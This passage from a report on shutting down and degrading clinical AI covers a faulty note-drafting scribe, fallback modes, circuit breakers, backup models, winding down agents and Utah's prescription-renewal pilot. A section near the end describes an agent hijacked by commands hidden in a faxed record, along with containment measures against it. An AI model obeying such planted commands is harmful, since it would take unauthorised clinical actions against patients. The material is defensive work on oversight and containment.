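Some of the text written before the stop will be in unsigned drafts. It is better to keep these drafts, attach a warning and prevent anyone from signing them with a single click. Deleting them would remove the faults, but could also remove the only account of a visit. General practitioners interviewed for *The Perceptions of Potential Prerequisites for Artificial Intelligence in Danish General Practice* wanted a "backstop" in the EHR to collect anything an AI tool had handled but no staff member had acknowledged. Such a list would also help after a shutdown, when abandoned drafts are easy to forget.

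Cached summaries are harder to find. A chart-summary tool may store its output so that the next reader doesn't have to wait, and a summary written on Tuesday could repeat a false "chest pain" from Monday's note. If the tool is still running after the stored copy is deleted, it will read the same note and produce the same error. The hospital therefore has to mark the suspect notes so that other tools leave them out or warn the reader.

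Signed notes are the most serious problem left after a hard stop, because other clinicians treat them as checked. A signature is weak evidence that someone looked for this particular fault. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* reports an experiment whose results suggest that physicians may struggle to detect a malfunctioning system. Requiring them to make their own assessment did not improve their oversight. The experiment concerned diagnosis, not notes, so it is only indirect evidence. Staff can also copy false statements from signed notes into referral letters, problem lists and insurance claims.

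Staff may also turn to tools the hospital has not approved, though this is a prediction rather than a measured effect of shutdowns. A clinician who has stopped typing full notes could paste a patient's history into a public chatbot to save time. This could expose private data, and the hospital would not see the chatbot's faults, whereas it can investigate those in its own system. The shutdown notice should therefore name an approved alternative, even if it is slower.

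### The first hour

At 10:00 on Wednesday, an authorised member of staff uses the switch. This removes the scribe's button from the EHR and sends the vendor's app an instruction to stop drafting. The app keeps recording the roughly 200 visits in progress until each one ends, then saves the audio. All 400 clinicians receive a notice that AI drafting is off, that they should write their own notes, and that notes drafted since Monday may be missing the word "no".

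At 10:05, the team finds that two new drafts a minute are still arriving, down from about 13 before the stop, because some phones have not fetched the new setting. The team blocks the scribe at the gateway, and the last draft arrives at 10:08. The audio is safe because the app stores it separately from the drafting requests.

By 10:15, the team has put a warning on the unsigned drafts. If clinicians sign their notes about an hour after each visit, roughly 800 drafts are waiting, and about four of them are faulty. Next, the team tells the people who run the chart-summary tool to clear summaries based on scribe notes written since Monday and to exclude those notes for now.

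At 10:30, the hospital asks the vendor when it last changed the model and asks it to halt any scheduled deletion of recordings, transcripts or logs. Someone also checks that the hospital can still open the recordings, because suspending the account to stop the model might have blocked access to them.

Staff spend the remaining half-hour on patients whose care could be affected that day by a wrong note. They compare the list of scribe notes since Monday with the people now in the emergency department, awaiting surgery or about to start a new drug. Clinicians read those patients' notes first and confirm important details with the patients. By 11:00, the stop has prevented about four more faulty notes. More than 80 faulty notes may still be in the record under a clinician's signature, and the hospital has identified only two.

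### The look-back

*A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* gives priority, after a harmful output, to protecting patients, telling them candidly what has been established, preserving evidence and escalating the problem to the right people. It does not give a search procedure, so the steps below are based on the kind of fault in the running example.

The search starts with the version logs, because the hospital needs to know when the scribe's behaviour changed. The EHR's own history may show no change, since the update happened on the vendor's side. A fuller record could contain what ClinGuard logs in each entry: the time, the data and rules behind a decision, the exact build of the checking software and a digital fingerprint of the previous entry, so that later editing can be detected. Even this log could miss an update if the provider didn't change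 the model's name.

Hospitals can't rely on the provider to keep the evidence. Ansari found that OpenAI kept its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default and Google kept its standard ones for 90. OpenAI customers could also arrange for no retention. Thirty days of logs would easily cover this fault, but would have covered only a small part of the three-year failure of the thyroid-test reminder in Boston.

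Reviewers next set the time window. The vendor confirms that it changed the model on Sunday night, so the window runs from Monday's first visit to the last draft at 10:08 on Wednesday. If the vendor had no answer, reviewers could check about 600 notes from the previous Friday, enough for a 95% chance of catching the fault if it was already present. A clean sample would suggest that Friday was safe, but less strongly if the vendor had released the update gradually, because fewer notes would have been affected at first.

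The window contains about 17,600 notes, of which about 88 are faulty. At five minutes each, checking them all against their transcripts would take nearly 1,500 hours. An automated grader as good as the one in the earlier example would find 66 of the 88 and wrongly flag about 175 correct notes. Reviewers could check those 241 notes in about 20 hours. If the provider still offers the old model, the hospital can also run the saved transcripts through it and look for findings recorded as present in one version's note and as absent in the other's. If the transcript itself is missing the "no", reviewers have to listen to the recordings instead.

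The grader would miss about 22 faulty notes. Reviewers can reduce the danger by reading every note that led to an admission, a procedure or a new prescription, whether or not the grader flagged it. This won't catch every faulty note, so they should also sample the unflagged notes to estimate how many errors remain.

The clinician who saw the patient should correct the note, using the recording where memory fails. The clinician adds a dated amendment and keeps the original text accessible, because anyone reviewing the patient's care later needs to know what colleagues read at the time. Staff then trace where the error was copied. If the false "chest pain" went into a referral letter, they must send the correction to the receiving clinic, and they must also redo any summary based on the old note.

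The last step is to tell patients. Those whose treatment may have changed need a call from a clinician who can explain the error and arrange any further care. Others with a confirmed error can receive a message with the corrected note. It is harder to decide what to tell the roughly 17,500 people whose notes have no confirmed error, since about 22 of them may still have a faulty note. The hospital could ask them all to read their notes online and report mistakes. Patients are well placed to notice errors such as a record of chest pain they never had, but the message would alarm many people whose notes are correct, and it would miss those who don't use the portal.

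## How can the system be cut back instead of stopped?

Wednesday's hard stop left 400 clinicians writing their own notes, although 99.5% of the scribe's notes did not have the fault. Graceful degradation is meant to preserve some of the scribe's help. Khashu (2026), in *Operationalizing trustworthy artificial intelligence in clinical and operational workflows*, argues that a clinical AI system whose performance is falling should default to a mode that preserves human control instead of continuing to produce misleading output. The paper is conceptual and does not test the idea. The table below lists eight such modes for an ambient scribe, from mildest to most severe. The entries and their order are design reasoning based on how the tools work.

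| Mode | Failure it contains | Failure it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback to an earlier version | Faults that arrived with an update | Older faults, faulty input data, and any security hole the update had closed |
| Another model | An outage, or a fault in one model | Transcription errors, faulty input, and weaknesses that both models share |
| Fewer uses or patient groups | A fault confined to certain inputs, or harm in the riskiest visits | The same errors in every visit that keeps the tool |
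| Compulsory checking against the source | False or missing content that a careful reader can find | Errors in the source itself, and errors the checker overlooks |
| No write access | Unauthorised actions and direct changes to the record | False text that someone reads, believes and copies |
| Transcript or quoted text only | Inventions and omissions in the model's rewriting | Misheard words, and relevant passages the tool fails to quote |
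| Fixed rules | Unpredictable text | Cases that the authors of the rules did not foresee |
| People only | All new errors by the model | Errors already in the record, and ordinary human mistakes |

Rollback suits the running example because the fault came with Sunday night's update and clinicians would keep a tool they know. But only the vendor can roll the model back, and only if the model provider still offers the old version. The vendor also has to restore the old version's prompt, since instructions tuned for one version may work badly with another.

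Restricting the tool works best when the fault has a pattern. In the imagined hospital that Kellogg and colleagues describe, summaries lost information only when the input was long, so staff could have switched them off only for long charts. The lost negations have no such pattern. If the hospital withdrew the scribe from the quarter of visits where a false symptom would matter most, the number of faulty notes would fall from 40 a day to about 30, though those 30 should do less harm.

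If compulsory checking takes five minutes a note, a clinician with 20 notes a day would spend an hour and 40 minutes comparing them with the transcripts, which could easily cancel the time the scribe saves. A narrower check would be quicker. For this fault, the software could link each symptom recorded as present to the matching passage in the transcript and block the signature until the clinician has opened each passage. Clinicians may open a passage without reading it, so reviewers would still need to sample the signed notes.

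Removing write access does little to make a scribe safer, because a clinician who copies the draft by hand also copies the mistaken "chest pain". It makes an agent much safer, because the agent can then only propose an appointment or an order for someone else to enter. It may therefore be one of the first steps to take for agents, even though it is halfway down the table.

A transcript gives the clinician far more to read than a note. At about 150 words a minute, a 15-minute visit produces more than 2,000 words, compared with perhaps 300 in a note. Fixed rules require less reading than a transcript, but they also do less. For a scribe, they might produce a form with standard headings and the current medication list copied from the EHR. People-only mode removes the model altogether and depends on staff having the time and a rehearsed procedure.

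The hospital can combine these modes, for example by rolling back the model and requiring checks for the first day. The safest combination depends on what each clinic would lose.

### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker is software that counts failed calls to another service and, after too many, blocks further calls and switches to a fallback automatically. *Circuit Breaker* (2014), which credits Michael Nygard's book *Release It* with popularising the pattern, explains its three states with short code examples. A closed breaker lets requests through, as a closed electrical circuit carries current. An open breaker refuses them immediately. A half-open breaker lets a trial request through to check whether the service has recovered.

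Suppose the scribe's gateway has a breaker with a 60-second limit on each request. It opens after five failures in a row and waits two minutes before each trial request. With 800 notes an hour, a request arrives every 4.5 seconds. One afternoon the model stops responding for about six minutes.

| Time | Event | State of the breaker |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00:00 | The model stops answering | Closed |
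| 14:01:00 | The first unanswered request reaches its time limit | Closed, with one failure |
| 14:01:18 | The fifth request in a row times out | Open |
| 14:03:18 | The wait ends and one trial request goes through | Half-open |
| 14:04:18 | The trial times out | Open |
| 14:06:18 | A second trial request goes through | Half-open |
| 14:06:43 | A draft comes back | Closed, with no failures |

By the time the breaker opens, 13 more requests are waiting, so 18 clinicians wait a full minute and get no answer. About 70 others go straight to the fallback. Without the breaker, some 80 would have waited, and their requests would have added to the load on a failing service. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Pattern* sets a stricter test for recovery. The breaker closes only after a set number of successes in a row, and a single failure during the trial period opens it again.

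The breaker needs a separate rule for what happens to the 70 visits. *Circuit Breaker* suggests putting some tasks in a queue for later, or showing older data when they are good enough. A queue suits a scribe, because the app can save the recording and draft the note when the model is available again. Showing older data in a chart summary is more dangerous, because the summary might lack a blood result from an hour ago.

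Circuit breakers suit infrastructure failures, which tend to produce errors and delays that a breaker can count. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that infrastructure was the primary cause of incidents in language-model services at Microsoft.

The breaker can't count the fault in the running example as a failure. On Monday the scribe returned 8,000 notes within the time limit, so the breaker recorded 8,000 successes, including 40 for notes that had lost a negation. In the simple design, each success also resets the failure count to zero. Real services have had similar faults. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) describes three bugs that Anthropic reported in 2025, one of which misrouted up to 16% of the requests made to a Claude model. The interface that customers' software used did not change.

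A breaker can respond to false content if something else detects it, but it will be only as reliable as that detector. The automated grader in the earlier example flags about 80 notes on a normal day and about 110 after the update. A breaker that opened after five flags in a row would almost never trip, because the flagged notes are scattered among thousands of others. A breaker that opened at 105 flags in a day would have about a 70% chance of opening by the end of Monday and would give roughly one false alarm in a year of weekday clinics.

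### Backup models and shared causes

When a breaker opens, it often sends requests to a second model, which protects less if both services fail for the same reasons. According to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime*, Anthropic reported in early September 2026 that its API had been available 99.5% of the time over the previous 90 days, and OpenAI reported 99.94% for its own. A service that is available 99.5% of the time is down for about 44 hours a year.

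If two such services fail independently, the chance that both are down at a given moment is 0.005 × 0.005, or 0.0025%, which comes to about 13 minutes a year. If a tenth of each one's 44 hours of annual downtime comes from causes they share, such as an outage in a common cloud region, those causes take both down for 4.4 hours a year, about 20 times as long. Independent failures that happen to overlap add about 11 minutes.

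Evidence is mixed on whether one provider's service can reliably back up another's. *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* (Chu, Talluri and colleagues, 2025) examined outages at three providers up to August 2024, found no correlation between providers and suggested using one service as another's backup. But in the same data, ChatGPT had an outage on seven of the 29 days when Claude had one (24%), compared with 11% of all days. This does not prove a shared cause, because seven days is a small sample and both companies' services failed more often on weekdays, but it is also weak support for assuming that outages are independent. Failures peaked between 8:00 and 16:00 Pacific time, so the lost hours fall largely when US clinics are open.

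At least some later outages have shared a cause. On 18 November 2025, ChatGPT and reportedly Claude had problems during an outage at Cloudflare, whose network delivers about a fifth of the world's websites. SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025) put the downtime at about five and a half hours. Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, traced the outage to a change in the permissions of one of Cloudflare's databases. A hospital whose connection to its model did not pass through Cloudflare might have kept access.

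On 3 September 2026, incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic overlapped for 78 minutes, according to times reported by Notebookcheck. That is six times the 13 minutes of overlap expected in a whole year if the two companies' outages were independent. The comparison is rough because the companies reported problems rather than a complete loss of service, and OpenAI's notice listed parts of ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. Grok also had trouble that day, while Google posted no outage notice for Gemini. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* reported that the providers had identified no common cause, so the overlap could have been a coincidence or the result of a hidden dependency.

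A second model from the same company is a weaker backup than one from another company. Chu and colleagues found that 72% of Anthropic's incidents affected all three of the services they tracked, compared with 8% for OpenAI's four. IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026) recorded a 78-minute incident in which errors rose across at least five Claude models at once. Models from two providers can also depend on the same hospital gateway or internet connection. A model on the hospital's own server, like the one in Brussels, doesn't need the internet connection, but a power cut in the building could still stop it.

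Two models can also make the same mistake while both are running. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. The more accurate the models were, the more their errors coincided, even when they came from different companies.

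A vote among many models doesn't reliably remove shared errors either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but the models that failed usually agreed on the same wrong answer. Both studies used exam-style questions, so they don't measure how often two scribes would omit the same negation.

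A backup model can repeat the main model's errors because it receives the same input. If the transcription software has written "do" for "don't", the backup is likely to write the same false statement. A model used to grade another can also share its errors. Kim and colleagues found that a grader overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked their wrong answers as correct when it would have given the same ones. A hospital that uses one model to check another therefore needs to compare the grader's verdicts with those of human reviewers.

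### Two published fallback designs

In *An Agentic LLM Framework for Autonomous Surgical Continuum Monitoring*, Pylarinou, Gortzis and colleagues (2026) propose six language-model agents to follow heart and lung surgery patients from consent to rehabilitation. Each agent has a rule-based substitute that takes over if the model needs more than two seconds, returns a software error or tries to use a tool outside its approved list. The system logs the switch and alerts a clinician.

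Some triggers concern the patient rather than the software. In the operating theatre, the rules act when mean arterial pressure stays below 65 mmHg for more than 30 seconds, even if the model is working. Pylarinou and colleagues estimate that the rules respond in under a tenth of a second, while a full cycle of model reasoning takes 0.8 to 1.5 seconds. In one of their scenarios, blood pressure collapses as a patient comes off the heart-lung machine. The rules alert the theatre team immediately, and the model's assessment reaches the anaesthetist about a second later.

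If the two-second limit covers the whole cycle instead of each call to the model, sound but slow reasoning would often trigger the fallback in ordinary use. The design lets an agent revise its reasoning up to twice, and the team estimates that a second revision alone adds 0.8 to 1.5 seconds.

*AI Agents for Multimodal Oncology Diagnosis* (Yang, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a fallback for agents that assemble scans, pathology reports and genetic tests for cancer specialists. When a tool fails, it returns a typed error, which identifies the kind of failure. The agent can then retry a limited number of times, switch to an already validated alternative tool, or return a partial result that states what is missing. If none of these is suitable, it abstains and passes the case to a person. Repeated time-outs open a circuit breaker, and the log records both the failed attempt and what the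 agent did instead.

If a genetic test is still pending, for example, the agent could summarise the scan and the pathology, mark the genetic evidence as unavailable and revise the summary later. If the software cannot read a scanned report, the agent must not invent its contents. A scribe could likewise leave the medication section blank, note that the recording was unclear and draft the rest.

Neither design has been tested in patient care. Pylarinou and colleagues describe a proposed architecture and work through their scenarios on paper, without running the software. Yang and colleagues call their agent workflow a set of design propositions, and the only evaluation of a complete oncology agent they cite used 20 simulated cases.

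### The fallback is a clinical system too

The main objection to cutting a system back is that the fallback also affects patients, and the hospital may know less about it than about the system it replaces. Suppose the scribe normally loses a negation in 0.1% of notes, or eight a day, and an untested backup loses one in 1%, or 80 a day. Switching to this backup on Wednesday would have doubled the number of faulty notes. The drafts would have looked just as polished, so clinicians would have had no reason to read them more carefully.

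The surgical design has the same problem. Its substitutes reproduce the logic of the team's earlier rule-based system, and Pylarinou and colleagues write that such agents "fail silently on novel scenarios", such as a patient with an unusual combination of an irregular heartbeat, a wound infection and kidney impairment three days after surgery. If the language model went down, this patient would depend on the rules the team built the model to improve on.

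Routine monitoring won't reveal much about a fallback because the fallback rarely runs. If it covers for a service 0.5% of the time, it writes about 40 of the 8,000 notes on an average day. A daily random sample of 100 notes would include one of them only every two days on average.

The hospital can reduce this risk by testing the backup before it is needed. The backup can draft notes from real recordings without showing them to anyone treating the patient, and reviewers can compare the drafts with the recordings. If they find no lost negations in 600 notes, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.5% of notes contain one. That would still allow almost 40 faulty notes a day, so they also need to test the backup on recordings chosen to contain many negations, doses and allergies. They have to repeat the test when the backup changes, which can happen without notice if it is also a hosted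 model.

Visible labels address the second half of the objection, that users may not realise the quality has dropped. Khashu argues more generally that a system that fails silently can keep influencing decisions long after it stops being reliable. A banner might read "Backup model in use. Check all symptoms and doses." The label should stay on the note after the clinician signs it, because later readers won't have seen the banner. But staff may stop noticing a label that is always there.

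A time limit prevents an emergency arrangement from becoming permanent through neglect. It also keeps the fallback within the conditions it was validated for, since a mode that is acceptable for an afternoon may not be for six months. A hospital might approve the backup until the end of the clinic day, after which a named person must renew the approval or move to a stricter mode. When the limit expires, the system should never return automatically to the version that failed. These three measures are also based on design reasoning, and each adds work for the staff who run them.

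### Testing updates

The hospital would need a fallback less often if it caught faulty updates before clinicians used them. Chishti and colleagues propose that organisations using hosted models write their own tests instead of relying on the provider's. The organisation first writes a production contract, a rule with a measurable threshold for what the model must do. It then groups its tests by type of risk and scores each group separately. A compatibility gate blocks the update or triggers a review if any group falls below its threshold.

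Separate scores matter because an average can hide the fault. On a test of 1,000 statements, 50 of them negations, the old scribe might get 900 right, including every negation. If the new one corrects 30 of the old one's mistakes but gets ten negations wrong, its overall score rises from 90% to 92% while its score on negations drops from 100% to 80%. A contract that required every symptom the patient denied to be recorded as denied would block the update.

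Chishti and colleagues tried the method on seven Claude models with 25 programming tasks, running each task three to five times. Login and database code stayed stable across versions, but output that had to follow a strict format changed more. One database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day and failed one the next. The team suspected an unannounced change to the model but acknowledged that providers disclose too little to distinguish such changes from the normal variation in a model's answers. The trial was small and run by hand, its thresholds were set by intuition, and none of the tasks was clinical. Stanford applies a similar idea in a hospital by rerunning the test sets for its automations.

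A gate can block an update only if the hospital can refuse it. Sunday night's change reached the scribe without the hospital's approval, so running the same tests every night could have warned staff before Monday's clinics but could not have blocked the change. The response would then have been to roll back the update, change the prompt or switch to the fallback.

Where the hospital does control the timing of an update, it can release it to a few users first, which engineers call a canary deployment. Yang and colleagues recommend this for updates to the medical knowledge that an agent draws on, and they recommend agreeing on criteria for rollback beforehand. If 20 of the 400 clinicians had received the new scribe, it would have written 400 notes a day, two of them faulty. Reviewers sampling 100 of those notes a day would still have needed about two and a half days to find the first lost negation,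 but by then the scribe would have written about five faulty notes instead of 100.

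## How is an agent or a patient conversation stopped part-way?

An agent stopped part-way can leave half-finished work in other people's systems, unlike a faulty scribe, whose text must still be signed. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* (Thongprayoon, Pesce and Cheungpasitporn, 2026) describes how clinical agents break a goal into steps. A stop can fall between any two of these steps.

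An instant stop can create a new hazard. The agent may have cancelled an old prescription without sending its replacement. It may have marked a referral as done before the referral left the hospital, so nobody will chase it. Agents that follow patients for months, as Thongprayoon and colleagues propose for kidney disease, add a hazard that appears later. If the only reminder to recheck a patient's potassium in two weeks is in the agent's schedule, that reminder is lost when the agent stops.

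### Winding the work down

The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Health Industry AI Cyber Governance Framework Implementation Guide* (2026) is voluntary guidance from a coalition of US health organisations. It calls for hospitals to be able to interrupt an agent mid-sequence, hold its pending actions for human review and preserve its state for investigators. Hospitals should also stop actions in progress from completing, where feasible, and make sure no patient is harmed meanwhile. These last two aims can conflict. If the agent has cancelled a drug but not yet ordered its replacement, blocking the new order can harm the patient by leaving them without either drug. The guide has no procedure for resolving this conflict, so the sequence below is design reasoning. It resembles the machinery stop that brings a machine to rest before cutting its power.

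The hospital first closes the agent's task queue, the list of jobs waiting for it, so that no new job starts. It then freezes risky actions, such as sending prescriptions, in every job that has not yet changed anything. Jobs that have already changed something need to be finished or reversed, and three ideas from software engineering help with that.

A transaction is a group of changes that a database makes together or not at all. If the power fails halfway, the database discards the partial changes. This works well inside one system, but a hospital's EHR can't normally include a pharmacy's computer in its transactions.

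A compensating action is a new action that counteracts an earlier one, such as a cancellation sent after a prescription. Unlike a true reversal, it may not undo all the effects of the earlier action. For example, the patient may already have collected the tablets before the cancellation arrives.

An action is repeat-safe if performing it twice has the same effect as performing it once. Setting an appointment's status to "cancelled" is repeat-safe, but sending a prescription is repeat-safe only if each prescription has a unique reference number that lets the pharmacy's software discard a second copy. If the connection is lost during a stop, staff may not know whether the last action arrived, but they can send it again if it was repeat-safe.

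Suppose an agent has 40 jobs waiting and six under way when someone stops it. Three of the six have only read charts, so they can go back to the queue. Two are between linked actions and finish within seconds. The sixth has sent a referral but received no acknowledgement. People must then take over 44 jobs, including the three returned to the queue and the unacknowledged referral. Each job needs a named person and a deadline, because people sharing an inbox may all assume that someone else has dealt with it. The handover list should also include checks the agent had scheduled for later.

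Finally, staff reconcile the agent's log with the patient's record and the systems that received its actions. The log alone is not enough, because an entry that reads "referral sent" may only mean that the agent tried to send it, so someone phones the clinic about the missing referral.

### A medication change in five steps

A patient with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes, takes the blood thinner apixaban twice a day but keeps forgetting her evening tablet. Her doctor approves a switch to rivaroxaban, which she would take once a day. Taking neither drug would raise her risk of a stroke, and taking both could cause dangerous bleeding. The table shows what happens if the agent stops after each step.

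| Last step completed | What the patient faces | Safe to stop here? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Cancel apixaban | She has no valid prescription for either drug and may run out of tablets | No |
| 2. Send rivaroxaban to the pharmacy | She may take both drugs, because nobody has told her to stop apixaban | No |
| 3. Update the medication list | The chart is right, but she may still take both | No |
| 4. Message her with instructions | She has instructions, but nobody will check that she read them | Only briefly |
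| 5. Book a pharmacist's call for two days later | The switch is complete, with a check to follow | Yes |

The hospital can remove most of the danger by reordering the same five steps and grouping three of them.

| Last step completed | What the patient faces | Safe to stop here? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Book the pharmacist's call | She stays on apixaban, and the pharmacist finds that the switch is unfinished | Yes |
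| 2. Message her to continue apixaban until she has rivaroxaban, change over at the next dose and never take both | She stays on apixaban and at worst makes a wasted trip to the pharmacy | Yes |
| 3–5. Send rivaroxaban, then cancel apixaban and update the list | The switch is complete | Yes |

If a stop arrives during the last group, the software finishes the group before it halts. It sends the rivaroxaban prescription with a note that it replaces apixaban, and waits for the pharmacy's acknowledgement before cancelling anything. If no acknowledgement comes, apixaban stays on the medication list and a person takes over. The cancellation and the list update both happen in the EHR, so they can form one transaction.

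A power cut could still happen after one prescription is sent but before the other is cancelled. Both prescriptions would then be active, with only the message and the pharmacist's note to protect the patient. Staff should deal with such cases first, because patients don't always read portal messages.

This order suits a patient who can safely continue the old drug for a few days. If apixaban were causing serious bleeding, telling her to keep taking it would be dangerous. So a clinician has to approve the order of steps for each kind of switch, and the agent should leave urgent switches to people.

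### Patients in mid-conversation

When a patient chatbot malfunctions, the hospital can stop the model but keep the connection open, so that the patient sees a message in the same window or hears one on the same call. *An Evidence-Based Framework for Patient-Facing Artificial Intelligence Integration in the Emergency Department* (Rehman, Jarrett and colleagues, 2026) recommends pairing every such tool with an equivalent service from staff. It also recommends that a nurse reassess any patient who reports a high-risk change in symptoms, rather than letting software reassure them. The paper proposes a framework for emergency departments and does not test shutdowns.

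A live transfer to a person works well for one patient at a time. In Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), a reporter tried to renew a prescription through an AI service, which refused and transferred the reporter to a doctor by video. A shutdown, however, interrupts every conversation at once. If 60 patients are chatting and four nurses each need six minutes per patient, the last patients wait 84 minutes. If five of the 60 have mentioned urgent symptoms and go first, the nurses reach four of them immediately and the fifth after six minutes.

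Six minutes is still too long for someone with chest pain, and a search for urgent words will miss patients who describe their symptoms unusually, so everyone should immediately get a fixed emergency message. It should state that the chat has stopped, that new messages may go unread, and that anyone with chest pain, trouble breathing or another emergency should call the emergency number now instead of waiting for a nurse. The hospital should write and translate this text beforehand and store it outside the model so the fault can't alter it.

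Some patients will have put down the phone before the message appears, so staff need a list of interrupted conversations with each patient's last message and contact details. Rehman and colleagues propose giving every automated check-in after discharge a responsible member of staff and a target response time, and the same rule suits following up interrupted conversations. Follow-up is impossible if the service doesn't know who the patient is. Doctronic, the company whose service the Axios reporter tried, also runs a general health chat that is anonymous by default.

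### Prescription renewal in Utah

More has been published about the limits of Utah's pilot with Doctronic than about those of most clinical agents. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, lets the company's AI renew existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle. The software checks Surescripts, a network of US prescription records, then asks about side effects, other drugs and recent illness. It can't start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

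A single renewal is halted and sent to a physician if there is a newer prescription with a different dose, conflicting information, clinical complexity, or a request from the patient or pharmacist. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, also mentions "hard stops" for controlled substances. These stops limit what the AI may renew but do not shut the service down.

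Either the state's AI office or Doctronic can end the whole pilot by terminating the agreement at any time and for any reason. Doctronic then loses its protection from state enforcement. The agreement lists measures such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but it sets no threshold at which renewals must stop. It also has no clause on renewals under way at termination, so a patient with three tablets left could be waiting for an answer when the service ends.

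How many unreviewed prescriptions a stop would leave behind depends on the phase of Utah's pilot. In phase one, which covers the first 250 patients, a physician approves each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In phase two, physicians review prescriptions for the next 1,000 patients after they are issued. In phase three, physicians review only a monthly sample of 5–10%. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board called for immediate suspension. Officials refused because a physician was still reviewing every decision (Utah Division of Professional Licensing, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). That argument will no longer apply from phase two, when prescriptions go out before a physician reviews them.

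According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases over the first five months. The first physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations, and at least one of two physicians agreed with 97%. If the same rates held for 1,000 phase-two patients with one request each, the AI would send 720 renewals, and about 22 might need a second look because neither physician would support them. The agreement requires a review of all 720, but Fierce Healthcare describes phase two as a 10% sample, which would find about two of the 22.

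These figures come from a small sample reviewed by Doctronic's own physicians, and a renewal that lacked support wasn't necessarily dangerous. According to the state's status page, neither Doctronic nor the public reported a serious safety incident in roughly the first three months. Doctronic's own analyses, which used a published rating scale, rated the disagreements between its AI and the physicians as minor-to-moderate risk at most. According to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a physician still had to approve every renewal in October 2026. Utah has since approved a similar service from August AI. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes the same progression from review before a refill to review afterwards.

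Physicians who approve every renewal can take over the work if the AI stops. In phase three, when they review only a sample, a stop would suddenly leave them with 10 to 20 times as many cases. They would also need each patient's history. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether the pilot should depend on access to the electronic health record of the patient's regular provider, which would make reconciliation easier.

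### Stops for different levels of autonomy

The Health Sector Coordinating Council sorts clinical AI into five levels of autonomy. The last column of the table is an inference about what else a stop involves at each level.

| Level | How the AI works | What a stop must add |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assisted | It supports a person who keeps full control | A notice that the help has gone |
| 2. Augmented | It does complex work, and a person approves each action | Removal of proposals awaiting approval, so that nobody accepts one later |
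| 3. Partial autonomy | It acts within set bounds while people supervise | Finishing or reversing actions, transferring patients and reconciling records |
| 4. High autonomy | It acts alone and refers only exceptions | An automatic trigger, and enough staff to take over the routine work |
| 5. Full autonomy | It works without oversight; the guide calls this theoretical in clinical care | People who can reconstruct work that nobody was following |

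According to the guide, a level 2 system that can use other software may be riskier than a level 3 system that can't, so the level alone doesn't determine the danger. An agent that carries out clinical actions by itself counts as at least level 3, even if a person reviews them later. By that rule, Doctronic's service would move from level 2 to at least level 3 when phase two begins, although the AI and its list of drugs could stay the same.

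The guide sets minimum controls according to an agent's risk, not its autonomy. Low-risk administrative agents need a log and a defined set of tools. Agents that affect patients directly also need continuous monitoring, containment drills and a person to approve each consequential action. The appendix lists drills only for this highest tier, but the main text requires hospitals to test containment for agents at least once a year. The main text's broader rule is safer because even a scheduling agent can leave a patient without an appointment.

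### A hijacked agent

A controlled stop works only if the agent still follows the hospital's instructions. The agent may not do so if an attacker has taken it over, for example by hiding commands in a faxed record that it read. If the agent takes ten actions a minute, a two-minute wind-down gives the attacker 20 more actions. A few unfinished jobs are usually less dangerous, because staff can find them and telephone the patients. The hospital should therefore revoke a compromised agent's credentials at once, even if that leaves jobs unfinished.

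The hospital can limit the disruption from doing so by having a separate program handle the wind-down. In the medication example, the agent could submit the approved switch to this program, which has its own credentials and carries out the steps. ClinGuard similarly gives its model no permission to act directly. The separate program could still finish or reverse a switch after the agent has lost all access. But an attacker may have created some of the jobs, so a person must first confirm that a clinician approved each one.

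The Health Sector Coordinating Council also wants more than one person to authorise high-impact uses of the control that pauses an agent. This protects against an intruder or a careless employee shutting down a working service. But if this rule also applied to a hijacked agent, the attacker could keep acting until a second person approved the pause. It would be safer to let one person stop the agent and require two to restart it.

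## How does care continue while the model is off?

Once a hospital stops a model, people have to take over its work. Hospitals already rehearse something similar, called a downtime procedure, for when the whole record system is unavailable. Two US guides set out what a downtime procedure should contain. Both concern record systems, so applying them to language models is an extrapolation.

*Contingency Planning* (2025), from the US government's office for health information technology (ONC), is one of the eight SAFER guides that hospitals use to assess the safety of their EHRs. It recommends that hospitals make a complete off-site backup every day and keep a read-only copy of the record, ideally refreshed every hour, from which staff can print. Large hospitals should also have a second site, more than 50 miles away, that can run the whole EHR within eight hours. Staff should activate this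 site before an unplanned outage has lasted two hours.

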